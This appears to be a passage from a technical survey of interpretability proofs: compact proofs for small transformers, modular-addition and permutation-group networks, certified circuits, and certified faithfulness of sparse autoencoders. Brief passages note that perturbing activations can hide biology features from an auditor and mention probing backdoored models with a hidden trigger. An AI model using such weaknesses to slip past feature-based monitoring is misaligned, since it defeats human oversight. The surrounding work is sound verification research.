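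Over 100 random replacements, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Shuffling the original entries and drawing new ones from a normal distribution gave the same average. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers have some structure, which makes the errors larger than chance would. The errors are biggest where both numbers are large. Gross and colleagues suggest this is because a large maximum usually has a wide gap below it, so a small error in attention does little harm and there is less training pressure to remove it.

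However, this structure doesn't explain the loose bound. The true error is about 40% larger than a random one, while the quadratic proof's bound is 52 times the true error. The same proof would have failed even if the leftovers had been random. For this network, at least, the bound is loose mostly because the proof assumes the worst case, not because an undiscovered mechanism keeps the errors small.

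Gross has also mentioned what he called very preliminary evidence that points the other way. In networks trained on modular addition, randomizing the unexplained parts seemed to lower performance about as steeply as proofs lowered the bound. If random values lower performance that much, the original values were not noise, and the interpretation had left out something the network relied on. Gross concluded that there may be only a narrow range of explanations that leave a structureless remainder nobody can prove harmless.

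The two findings need not conflict, because they concern different networks and explanations of different quality. They also suggest randomizing the unexplained parts of a network before blaming noise for a weak proof. If the network still works, better interpretability alone is unlikely to fix a worst-case bound. If it stops working, the explanation is incomplete and the low bound is justified.

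Gross and colleagues lean towards the view that the errors in larger networks are real noise. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer. As an example, they cite work by Hänni and colleagues on error correction in randomly initialized networks. Such a network hasn't been trained, so it has no learned algorithm to discover. If its errors stay small, the explanation has to come from the statistics of random weights, which don't prove that errors stay small for any particular set of weights.

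### Changing the network to fit the proof

One remedy for idle parts is to train the network until they disappear. Gross said in the interview that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress this kind of noise. A modest reduction could be enough. The leftover error in the QK table is a product of four matrices, so halving each of them divides the recursive bound by 16, from 97 to about 6, which is close to the 5.67 achieved by the method that needs more computation. Since the network also uses the embedding matrices for other things, it might be safer to divide only the query and key leftovers by four each, which has the same effect.

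An engineer could even set the query matrix's leftover to zero, which would make the whole leftover product zero. This would probably do no harm here, since Gross said he thought replacing the QK table with its main component improves the network's performance. The proof would then be about the edited network, so people would have to use that one.

Suppression is less effective against the growth of error over many layers. It shrinks the new error δ at each layer but leaves K unchanged, and the factor of 29,500 in the ten-layer example depends on K. Lowering K means restricting how strongly each layer can respond to its input. Certified training restricts networks in a similar way, and the image classifiers trained this way for a larger radius lost a good deal of ordinary accuracy. A similar loss may be unacceptable in a language model.

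For busy parts, Gross proposes derandomization, which replaces an arrangement that works by chance with a systematic one that provably works. Such arrangements exist for nearly perpendicular vectors. One uses vectors with 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, divided into 101 blocks of 101. Each choice of a, b and c between 0 and 100 gives one vector. In block x, that vector has a 1 at the position given by the remainder of ax² + bx + c after division by 101, and zeros everywhere else. Because 101 is prime, two different formulas of this form agree for at most two values of x. Any two vectors therefore share at most two of their 101 ones, so their overlap is at most 2/101 ≈ 0.02.

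This short argument covers all 500 billion pairs of 101³ (about a million) vectors. The overlap it guarantees is only about twice the typical overlap of random vectors in the same space. But a trained network's features don't come in this arrangement. Somebody would have to move them into it without changing what the network does, then find a similar construction for each of the other places where the network relies on chance. Gross presented this as a research direction, not a method he had tried on a real network, and said he imagined there were further examples beyond the vectors.

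### Finding more structure

The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and describe it better. The bound of 5.67 in the QK table relies on the fact that, once the main components are removed, any two numbers have nearly the same overlap with any given direction in the residual stream. Gross and colleagues could not find a comparable fact about how the embedding, query and key matrices combine. They link this gap to their failure to get a good bound with fewer than vd² operations.

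Researchers can also train the explanation to leave out less. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a proof that treats the strongest feature at each neuron as explained and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Penalizing the remainder during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80%, but increased the error in rebuilding the network's activations by about 20%. The network didn't change, so the proof would still apply to the original model, though the bound would also have to include the larger rebuilding error.

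This approach depends on the unexplained errors still having structure to find. It looks most promising where randomizing those errors breaks the network, as it apparently did for modular addition. The gains may also carry over between networks. Gross told AXRP that he had thought the methods for bounding matrix errors might be specific to the largest-number task, but they turned out to be exactly the same in the later projects on modular addition and group multiplication.

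### Accepting less than a proof

A weaker guarantee can avoid the worst case. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast, suggested computing randomly chosen entries of the leftover product and checking that they are small. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the product has 2.5 billion entries. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all small, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all entries are large. In a random sequence of four tokens, the last token attends to three others, so large entries between different positions would affect at most about 3% of sequences. The last token's attention to itself involves only 50,000 entries, which a program could check one by one.

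This guarantee is sound in the same high-probability sense as randomized smoothing. The randomness comes from choosing which entries to inspect, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the weights and holds even if someone designed them to mislead. But it provides little information about the largest entry. A rare combination of tokens could still produce a large error, and ruling out rare failures would take far more samples.

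Gross thought the approach was promising but had not worked out the details. The same matrices often appear in several paths through a network, so it isn't obvious whether the samples for one path can be reused for another, or how to combine the results into a bound on the output. Nonlinear layers are also a problem, because the leftover is no longer a fixed table of entries to sample from.

A bolder step is to assume that unexplained terms behave like random ones unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 1,000 terms of size 0.01, this gives an estimated total of around 0.3 instead of a bound of 10. Gross and colleagues suggest this move from worst-case to typical-case claims as a possible way forward, and it resembles ARC's work on heuristic arguments. Gross reads that work as saying that people could prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and use default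 estimates or sampling for the rest. The result is no longer a formal guarantee. If the 1,000 signs happen to agree, because of an undiscovered mechanism or because somebody arranged them that way, the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 30, and people can't detect the error from the calculation.

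## Networks that learned modular addition and group multiplication

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP. Two follow-up projects, both with Gross as a co-author, tried to prove properties of networks with ReLU neurons. One studied addition modulo 59, and the other studied combining permutations. Several teams had already published explanations of how networks solve these tasks, but none had fully explained what the neurons do.

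### What earlier work had explained

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers between 0 and 58 and return the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. The network they studied most closely gets all 3,481 possible pairs right. They fixed its attention so that both numbers always get the same weight, leaving the MLP's 512 neurons as the only nonlinear part.

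Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 that networks trained on this task place the numbers around circles. On one of the circles in Yip and colleagues' network, each increase of 1 turns the point by 12/59 of a full turn. With k = 2π × 12/59, the number a sits at (cos ka, sin ka). The network gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer. One circle is not enough, because an answer that is off by 5 is only 60/59 of a turn away and scores 0.994 instead of 1. The network therefore adds up scores from four circles, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

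Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues worked out most of the steps for networks with fixed attention and called the result the "pizza" algorithm. Attention gives the two numbers equal weight, which produces the midpoint between their points on the circle. This midpoint is at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre, either at the angle s = k(a + b)/2 or half a turn from it. The score depends on the angle k(a + b), so the MLP has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity between the two possible angles, because it turns the half-turn difference into a full turn.

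Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every pair of inputs. This established what the MLP computes but not how, and the proof is no shorter than brute force. Gromov had proposed a formula for a similar network whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Yip and colleagues judged that he had not shown trained networks follow it.

### A sum that approximates an integral

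Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron uses mainly one of the four frequencies in both its input and output weights. Each neuron also has a phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints it responds to most, and the phase of its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. If we ignore the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron outputs ReLU(cos(s + φ)) and adds this to the score of c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ).

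With enough neurons, and phases spread around the circle, adding up these contributions approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. To see why the two sides are equal, write θ = s + φ. A full turn covers the same angles wherever it starts, so the integral runs over all θ whatever s is. The output weight becomes

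cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)) = cos 2θ cos(k(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ sin(k(a + b − c)).

The sine term cancels because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign. This leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, and that integral is ⅔ for every pair of inputs.

A small version with 12 neurons, whose phases are 30° apart, shows how good the approximation can be. When a + b = 0 and the candidate answer is the correct one, c = 0, only five neurons have an output above zero.

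| Phase | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's output | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| Weight towards the right answer | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Product | −0.25 | 0.433 | 1 | 0.433 | −0.25 |

The products add up to 1.366. Each neuron stands for a twelfth of the circle, which is 0.524 radians, so the estimate of the integral is 1.366 × 0.524 ≈ 0.715. The true value is ⅔, so the estimate from 12 neurons is about 7% too high. For an answer a quarter of a turn away, the products from the same five neurons cancel exactly, so the score is 0.

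In the trained network, the phases of the neurons with frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049. Phases placed at random would have gaps with a standard deviation close to their mean, so these phases are only slightly more evenly spaced than random ones, though Yip and colleagues describe them as roughly uniform. The network's sum is still within 5% of the integral.

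### Bounding the error

The proof bounds how far the network's sum can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a small table can describe it exactly, and it integrates to zero. The proof bounds the error for the |x|/2 part, where the function to integrate is |cos(s + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ).

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under this curve. The neuron's weights determine the rectangle's width, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase determines its height. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so at a distance x from the phase, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2x. A rectangle of width w centred on its phase therefore has an error of at most w²/2. This bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input and every candidate answer.

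With 116 equal, centred rectangles, the bound would be about 0.17, or 20% of the integral's average size. The real rectangles have different widths, and many are off-centre when the program lays them end to end, which raises the bound to 69%. Neurons whose output phase is not exactly double their input phase add another 16%. Because the curve repeats every half turn, Yip and colleagues then overlay its two halves, which makes the rectangles half as wide and lowers the bound from about 86% to 70%.

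| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

Yip and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 100%, because replacing the MLP's output with zero would give an error of 100%. Their bounds meet this standard but are 11 to 16 times the actual error. Much of the gap comes from assuming the worst slope everywhere and adding up the errors as if none cancelled, although a rectangle that overshoots the curve is often next to one that undershoots it. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this cancellation without a much longer calculation.

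The number of steps in the calculation is proportional to the number of neurons plus the modulus, 512 + 59. Running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications for each of its two matrices. This comparison somewhat understates the work a complete proof would take, because the calculation starts from the phases and widths. A complete proof would also have to read the MLP's roughly 131,000 weights and check how well they fit the formula.

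The bound doesn't guarantee any accuracy because it leaves out the biases, the path around the MLP and each neuron's response to frequencies other than its main one. An accuracy proof would also need to cover these parts and show that the total error is smaller than the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest incorrect score.

The result holds for most of the networks Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of 151 networks with different random seeds, each neuron's inputs and outputs had the same main frequency. These 100 networks used 358 circles in total, and in 82% of those the actual errors were all below 0.1. For these circles, the median bound was 47% of the integral's average size, and 99% of the bounds were non-vacuous.

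The analysis also explained why the trained network does better than the pizza formula predicts when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle. The midpoint of such a pair is at the circle's centre, so the MLP gets almost no signal from that circle. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer for these pairs because cos(k(a − b)) is then −1.

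### Combining shuffles

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the order of the inputs matters. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. The shuffles, with this rule for combining them, form the symmetric group S₅. The network receives two shuffles x and y and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as y followed by x. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs.

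The network has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each of the 120 possible answers. Researchers had published two explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the networks with representations, which assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. They didn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

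Stander and colleagues (2024) instead explained the networks with cosets. The 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, since combining any two of them gives another. Following each of them with the same shuffle produces a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card from place 1 to place 3. Stander and colleagues found that each neuron's inputs are nearly constant on cosets. For example, the number from y may depend only on where y moves the card from place 1, and the number from x only on which card x moves to place 3. If these match, the combined shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place 3, and the two numbers cancel. When the neuron is active, it raises the scores of answers that don't move the card from place 1 to place 3, so the network works by elimination.

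Wu and colleagues confirmed that both descriptions fit all the networks they examined, but neither determines what the network will answer. The coset account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel but not how large their sum is otherwise. If the sum were close to zero for many other pairs too, the network would confuse them. The account also leaves most of the output weights unspecified and omits the bias, a constant the network adds to each answer's score.

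### The ρ-set explanation

Wu and colleagues filled these gaps with ρ-sets, which they named after ρ, the symbol for a representation. A ρ-set is a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. For one representation of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each place a card can occupy. The network also learns another vector, whose dot products with these five give each place a number.

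The resulting circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each combination of a starting place and a final place. Take the neuron for starting place 1 and final place 3. It takes the number of the place from which x moves a card to place 3, and subtracts the number of the place to which y moves the card from place 1. If the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves the card from place 1 to place 3, relative to the other answers.

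For the right answer, the two places are the same for every card, so all five differences are zero and there is no penalty. For a wrong answer, the same five numbers appear on both sides but in a different order. The differences still add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer gets a penalty. For example, if an answer is right except that it swaps the final places of two cards that y left on places numbered 2 and 5, the differences for these cards are 3 and −3, and the penalty is 3.

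This argument requires only that the five numbers differ. The penalty depends on how a candidate answer differs from the right one, not on x and y themselves. The right answer's lead over the next-best answer is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and a proof can compute it from a single pair. Gross told AXRP that the project grew out of the same kind of symmetry in modular addition, where changing the inputs only shifts the starting point of the integral.

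The explanation also accounts for the earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the more common representation has five vectors, so a full circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The rarer representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

### Two verifiers and 100 networks

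Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier for each explanation. Both verifiers build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They compute a lower bound on the right answer's lead in the idealised network, then an upper bound on how much smaller that lead could be in the real network. If the first bound is larger than the second, the real network must also give the right answer. The proved accuracy is the share of the 14,400 pairs that pass this test.

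The ρ-set verifier also takes a label specifying each neuron's representation and vectors. An automated procedure finds these labels by fitting and clustering the weights. Wu and colleagues ran this procedure several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. The verifier is sound for any labels, so wrong ones can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

They trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. The table gives the average results.

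| Verifier | Networks | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 100 | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, only networks that fit the explanation | 55 | 91.7% | not reported |

The ρ-set verifier was about three times as fast as brute force. Its advantage should grow with the size of the group, because its running time grows with the square of the number of elements, while brute force's grows with the cube.

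The average was 50.4% because the verifier proved close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the extra vector differed from neuron to neuron, so different neurons assigned different numbers to the same place and the cancellation argument no longer held. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some of the combinations of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with only part of it, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

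The 55 networks that fit the explanation have an average proved accuracy of 91.7%, which accounts for the whole 50.4% average across all 100 networks, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%. The proved accuracy for the 45 networks that depart from the explanation must therefore be almost exactly zero. The verifier proved at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of the 100 networks, so about ten networks fit the explanation but fell short of that.

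Results for other groups were weaker. Wu and colleagues also obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on the 24 shuffles of four cards and on A₅, a group of 60 shuffles of five cards. But 48% of the four-card networks and 78% of the A₅ networks departed from the explanation, mostly because of missing combinations.

### Proofs as a grade for explanations

The group networks allow an unusually direct comparison between proofs and the usual tests of an explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions, in which they altered part of a network and measured the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53 and found the same effects, even though those networks can't be using cosets. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group.

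In tests of the coset account, swapping the weights that process the first and second inputs lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 3.9% in the modulo-53 networks and from almost 100% to 1% in the S₅ networks. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss in both sets of networks. The results were consistent with the coset account, but also with networks for which the account is false.

The proofs did distinguish between explanations. All 100 networks fit the descriptions based on representations and cosets, so these descriptions did not reveal that 45 of the networks worked differently from the rest. Wu and colleagues noticed the difference only because the ρ-set verifier failed on those 45.

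*Evaluating Explanations*, which Jaburi co-wrote, uses the two accounts of the group networks to show why the field needs a standard for choosing between explanations. It compares compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and finds that proofs capture many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation. Researchers can also use a proof to grade an explanation from any of the other methods. The paper calls the two accounts' mechanisms mutually inconsistent. Wu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the accounts are better described as incomplete, because a neuron's input weights fit the ρ-set description exactly when they fit both earlier ones.

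Gross wants such grades partly for explanations that AI systems produce. On AXRP, he gave the example of OpenAI using one GPT model to label the neurons of another. He praised the work but said it was hard to know how far to trust the labels or how much they help.

The main objection is that a loose bound may reflect a weak proof instead of a wrong explanation. For example, the coset verifier's bound was 0% even though the coset description is true of the networks. Wu and colleagues accept this and write that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against it. The bound also depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that their coset verifier may have made harsher worst-case assumptions than necessary.

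Yip and colleagues' bounds raise the same problem. Their explanation predicts the main part of the MLP's output to within 5%, but the proof guarantees only that the prediction is within 48–70%. Whether this gap counts against the explanation depends on what it was supposed to explain. It explains why a sum over neurons gives the right scores, but not why such uneven rectangles approximate the integral so accurately. A better account of how training arranges the neurons might close the gap, but so might a better theorem about numerical integration, which would involve no new knowledge of the network.

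The grade also depends on which property the proof is about. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the networks' loss, which takes the networks' confidence into account. They got no meaningful results, even with the explanation that gave good accuracy bounds, and they attribute this to adapting methods designed for accuracy.

These problems make it hard to rank explanations by their grades, because a skilled prover could get a better grade for a worse explanation. But Wu and colleagues' two verifiers share a method for bounding the gap between the idealised network and the real one, so comparing them is fairer than comparing unrelated proofs. The grades are most useful when researchers follow up on a low one by inspecting the network, as Wu and colleagues did.

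### Tasks with less symmetry

Both projects relied on the task's symmetry to cover many inputs with one calculation. Filan pointed out in the interview that group multiplication is the study of symmetry, while language seems much less symmetric. Gross replied that he meant something broader than rotations and reflections. In his sense, a network has a useful symmetry if it disregards some differences between inputs, such as those between synonyms, and treats the inputs alike in other respects. He argued that any network that generalizes must treat new inputs like ones it has seen, so there should be some symmetry that a proof can use.

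This is still a hope. Researchers could write the symmetry in modular addition and S₅ as an exact equation, but nobody has such an equation for synonyms. Yip and colleagues also call their approach highly labour-intensive and say it will need automated tools to be practical. *Evaluating Explanations* describes scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

The crosscoder project was an attempt to apply the approach to language models. Gross told AXRP that he planned to ignore how errors grow from layer to layer and measure only how strongly pairs of features interact. A crosscoder that fully explained a network would leave no large interactions, so a large one shows where the explanation is incomplete. He also wanted to see which interactions change when a model learns to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. These measurements don't prove anything about the model's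 output without the bound on how errors grow, but researchers can still use them to find the neurons they understand least.

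## Certified circuits and certified feature dictionaries

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove something about the network's performance. Researchers can also use a verifier to prove that the explanation itself, such as a circuit or a dictionary of features, matches the network for every input in a region. This goal is more modest than proving good performance, and existing verifiers can reach it for some networks.

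### Three guarantees for a circuit

Standard methods for finding circuits test each candidate on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces these tests with proofs. It divides a network into components, either neurons or filters (pattern detectors that an image network slides across the picture). A circuit keeps some components running and overwrites ("patches") the outputs of the rest.

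Their first guarantee is agreement over an input region. Let N(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let C(x; a) be the circuit's output when the patched components have the values a. The values a are fixed, usually at zero, and the circuit must satisfy

|C(x; a) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region.

In the main experiments on classifiers, the output is the logit of the correct class. The region consists of small boxes around three images from that class.

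The second guarantee is agreement under patching. Here the image x is fixed and the patched values vary:

|C(x; a) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the patched components can produce on inputs in the region.

This resembles the worst-case ablation in compact proofs, but the values come from a small region instead of from all possible inputs.

To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues combine the original network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two outputs. For the second guarantee, a full copy of the network runs on any input in the region and passes its activations to the circuit's patched components.

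The third guarantee is minimality, which can mean several things. Suppose a network takes two bits, p and q, and combines six components with exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components compute q, p, p, p XOR q, p XOR q, and 0, so the network's output is q. The circuit {q, p, p} also outputs q, and removing any single component breaks it. But removing both copies of p leaves {q}, which still works. The circuit {p, p XOR q} meets a stricter standard, because no smaller part of it works. But it has two components, and the smallest circuit, {q}, has one.

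### Searching for a small circuit

The main search algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. It deletes each one if the verifier can prove that the circuit would still satisfy the guarantee without it. The final circuit therefore satisfies the guarantee, and one pass takes one verification per component. A binary search needs far fewer verifications, but it ensures only that the circuit contains at least one component that can't be removed without violating the guarantee.

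A single pass finds a circuit with no smaller working part if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. In the XOR network, adding p to the working circuit {q} does break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that no addition breaks a working circuit under three conditions. The circuit must satisfy both agreement guarantees at once, the region for patching must include the region for inputs, and any values that two groups of components can produce separately must also be possible together.

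The last condition is hard to meet. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can each output 1, but never at the same time. Most trained networks probably violate the condition somewhere, so it is less certain that a circuit is minimal than that it agrees with the network. The verifier also stops branching after 45 seconds per query, so some removable components may stay in the circuit.

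Hadad and colleagues also look for the smallest possible circuit. If adding components never breaks a valid circuit, then every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each set whose deletion from the full network breaks the guarantee. The algorithm collects many such sets and finds the smallest group of components that includes at least one from each. The size of this group is a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit, and if the group itself passes verification, it is the smallest circuit. For a network with 34 neurons, checking every set of up to three neurons takes 6,579 verifications. In some runs, the simple one-pass search had already found a circuit whose size matched the lower bound.

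### How standard circuits compare

Hadad and colleagues ran the one-pass search on four small image networks, once with proofs and once with tests on the three images alone. They then used the verifier to check whether the standard circuits, found by testing, agreed with the network over the whole region. The table shows averages over at least 100 circuits per network.

| Network | Components | Standard circuit | Standard circuits that hold | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
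|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Photographs in ten classes | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

TaxiNet predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. The standard search took less than half a second per circuit on every network. All the certified circuits hold, because the algorithm deletes a component only after proving that the circuit still holds without it. The percentages exclude the 1–5% of standard circuits that the verifier could not verify or refute within the time limit.

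On the digits, the certified circuits had on average about four neurons that the standard ones lacked, and they left out fewer than one that the standard ones had. The standard search therefore found mostly relevant neurons but missed some that matter when the image changes slightly. The failure rate also depends on how strict the requirement is. When a circuit only had to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the standard digit circuits did so.

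Larger input regions require larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the standard circuits held, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters, and a circuit that contains almost the whole network explains very little.

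For the patching guarantee, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with standard ones, which are found by setting the components outside the circuit to zero or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the standard circuits satisfied the guarantee, depending on the network and the method. The verifier reached a conclusion less often for this guarantee, and it timed out on 31% of the photograph cases.

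This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the patched values come from nearly identical images, so a component outside the circuit still carries most of its information about the image. If the region contained only the original image, patching would change nothing, and even an empty circuit would pass. In one run that required both agreement guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from the results. At a radius of 0.005, the certified digit circuits for patching averaged 11.3 neurons, compared with about 20 for the standard ones. At 0.05 they averaged 23.2, so the smaller size at 0.005 probably reflects an easier test.

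### Networks that stand in for a layer

Interpretability researchers often look for features in language models instead of circuits of neurons, because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. They usually find features with sparse autoencoders. If h is the vector of activations at one position in the text, a sparse autoencoder computes

SAE(h) = D·φ(E·h + b) + c,

and training pushes the result towards h. The matrix E turns h into a long list of feature scores, and b shifts them. The function φ, which may be a ReLU, sets most of the scores to zero. The matrix D and the constants c then rebuild h from the remaining features.

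A transcoder has the same formula but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders as a variant of both in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as preliminary work. A crosscoder covers several layers, so one feature can appear in more than one of them.

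People then label each feature, usually by having another language model summarise the texts that activate it. An auditor could use the labels to check what a model is processing, but only if the sparse autoencoder or transcoder matches the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff studied whether it still matches the model when someone rewords the text.

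### What the attacks found

Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia and picked an ambiguous word in each. They paraphrased the text before that word at three levels: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rewrite the sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the activations at the chosen word and computed the smallest box containing them all. An attack then searched the box for activations that changed the 20 strongest features as much as possible.

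They did this for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured the overlap between the old and new top 20 as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. For one-word changes, the average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, so about 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained in the top 20. For full rewrites, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features. GPT-2's sparse autoencoders had the lowest overlap in both cases, and its transcoders had the highest.

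In one example, the word "culture" appears in a sentence about growing a laboratory sample. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology, and the attack removed all four from the top eight. An auditor relying on those features to spot a dangerous request would have missed it.

The attack searches a box around the paraphrases' activations, and most points in the box match no real sentence, so it doesn't show that any particular paraphrase has this effect. If two paraphrases differ in all 768 of GPT-2's activation values, the box includes every combination that takes some values from one and the rest from the other. The model's behaviour may also change, in which case the features should change too. Ladner and Althoff found that 21% of the one-word paraphrases already changed the model's next-token prediction.

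### Proving δ-equivalence

Stable features are not enough for a faithful interpretation. A stand-in that always reported the same features would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the stand-in's error. They call a sparse autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if

every entry of h − SAE(h) lies between −δ and δ, for every h in the set.

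For a transcoder, the condition applies to MLP(h) − TC(h), where TC(h) is the transcoder's output.

Their verifier, CORA, bounds this difference over the box. Before φ is applied, each feature score is a linear function of h, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range. From this range, CORA computes a line that approximates φ for that feature and a bound on the line's error. The stand-in then becomes one linear function plus an error term. In GPT-2, this reduces 24,576 features to one 768-by-768 matrix. CORA bounds the MLP similarly, layer by layer, and subtracts the two linear functions before computing the range of the difference.

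Subtracting one function from the other before computing the bound makes it much tighter, because whatever the two functions share cancels out. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

The verifier repeats the proof with different values of δ to find the smallest one it can certify. An attack searches the box for activations where the error is large. For each sentence, the true worst-case error lies between the error found by the attack and the certified limit, so a wider gap means the worst case is known less precisely. For the first-layer sparse autoencoder of Llama 3.2 1B, the median error found by the attack was 0.055 for one-word changes, and the median certified limit was 0.225. For full rewrites, the medians were 0.19 and 1.94.

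In GPT-2, the certified limit for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1. This offers only modest reassurance, because Ladner and Althoff found that perturbing the input changed the model's own activations by about the same amount. Both the certified limits and the attack results rose in later layers. The sparse autoencoders there must be less faithful, since a loose verifier would have raised only the certified limits.

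### Training a dictionary for verification

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 to reduce its certified error, much as certified training does for image classifiers. The median certified limit fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features. On average, 13.9 were active for the original sentence, down from 74.4. However, it reconstructed the activations of unaltered sentences slightly less accurately.

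The certified error is still large after retraining. The median certified limit was about 50 per activation value, which implies the original's was around 500. A typical paraphrase box extends only about 0.7 from its centre, so the stand-in's certified error is around 70 times the change the paraphrases cause.

The improvement was also smaller in a test that let every activation value vary by the same amount. The table shows the median certified limits.

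| Allowed change in each activation | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

When the activations could change only slightly, retraining made the limit almost three times worse, probably because it increased the error on the original activations. For larger changes, retraining lowered the limit by 41% to 70%.

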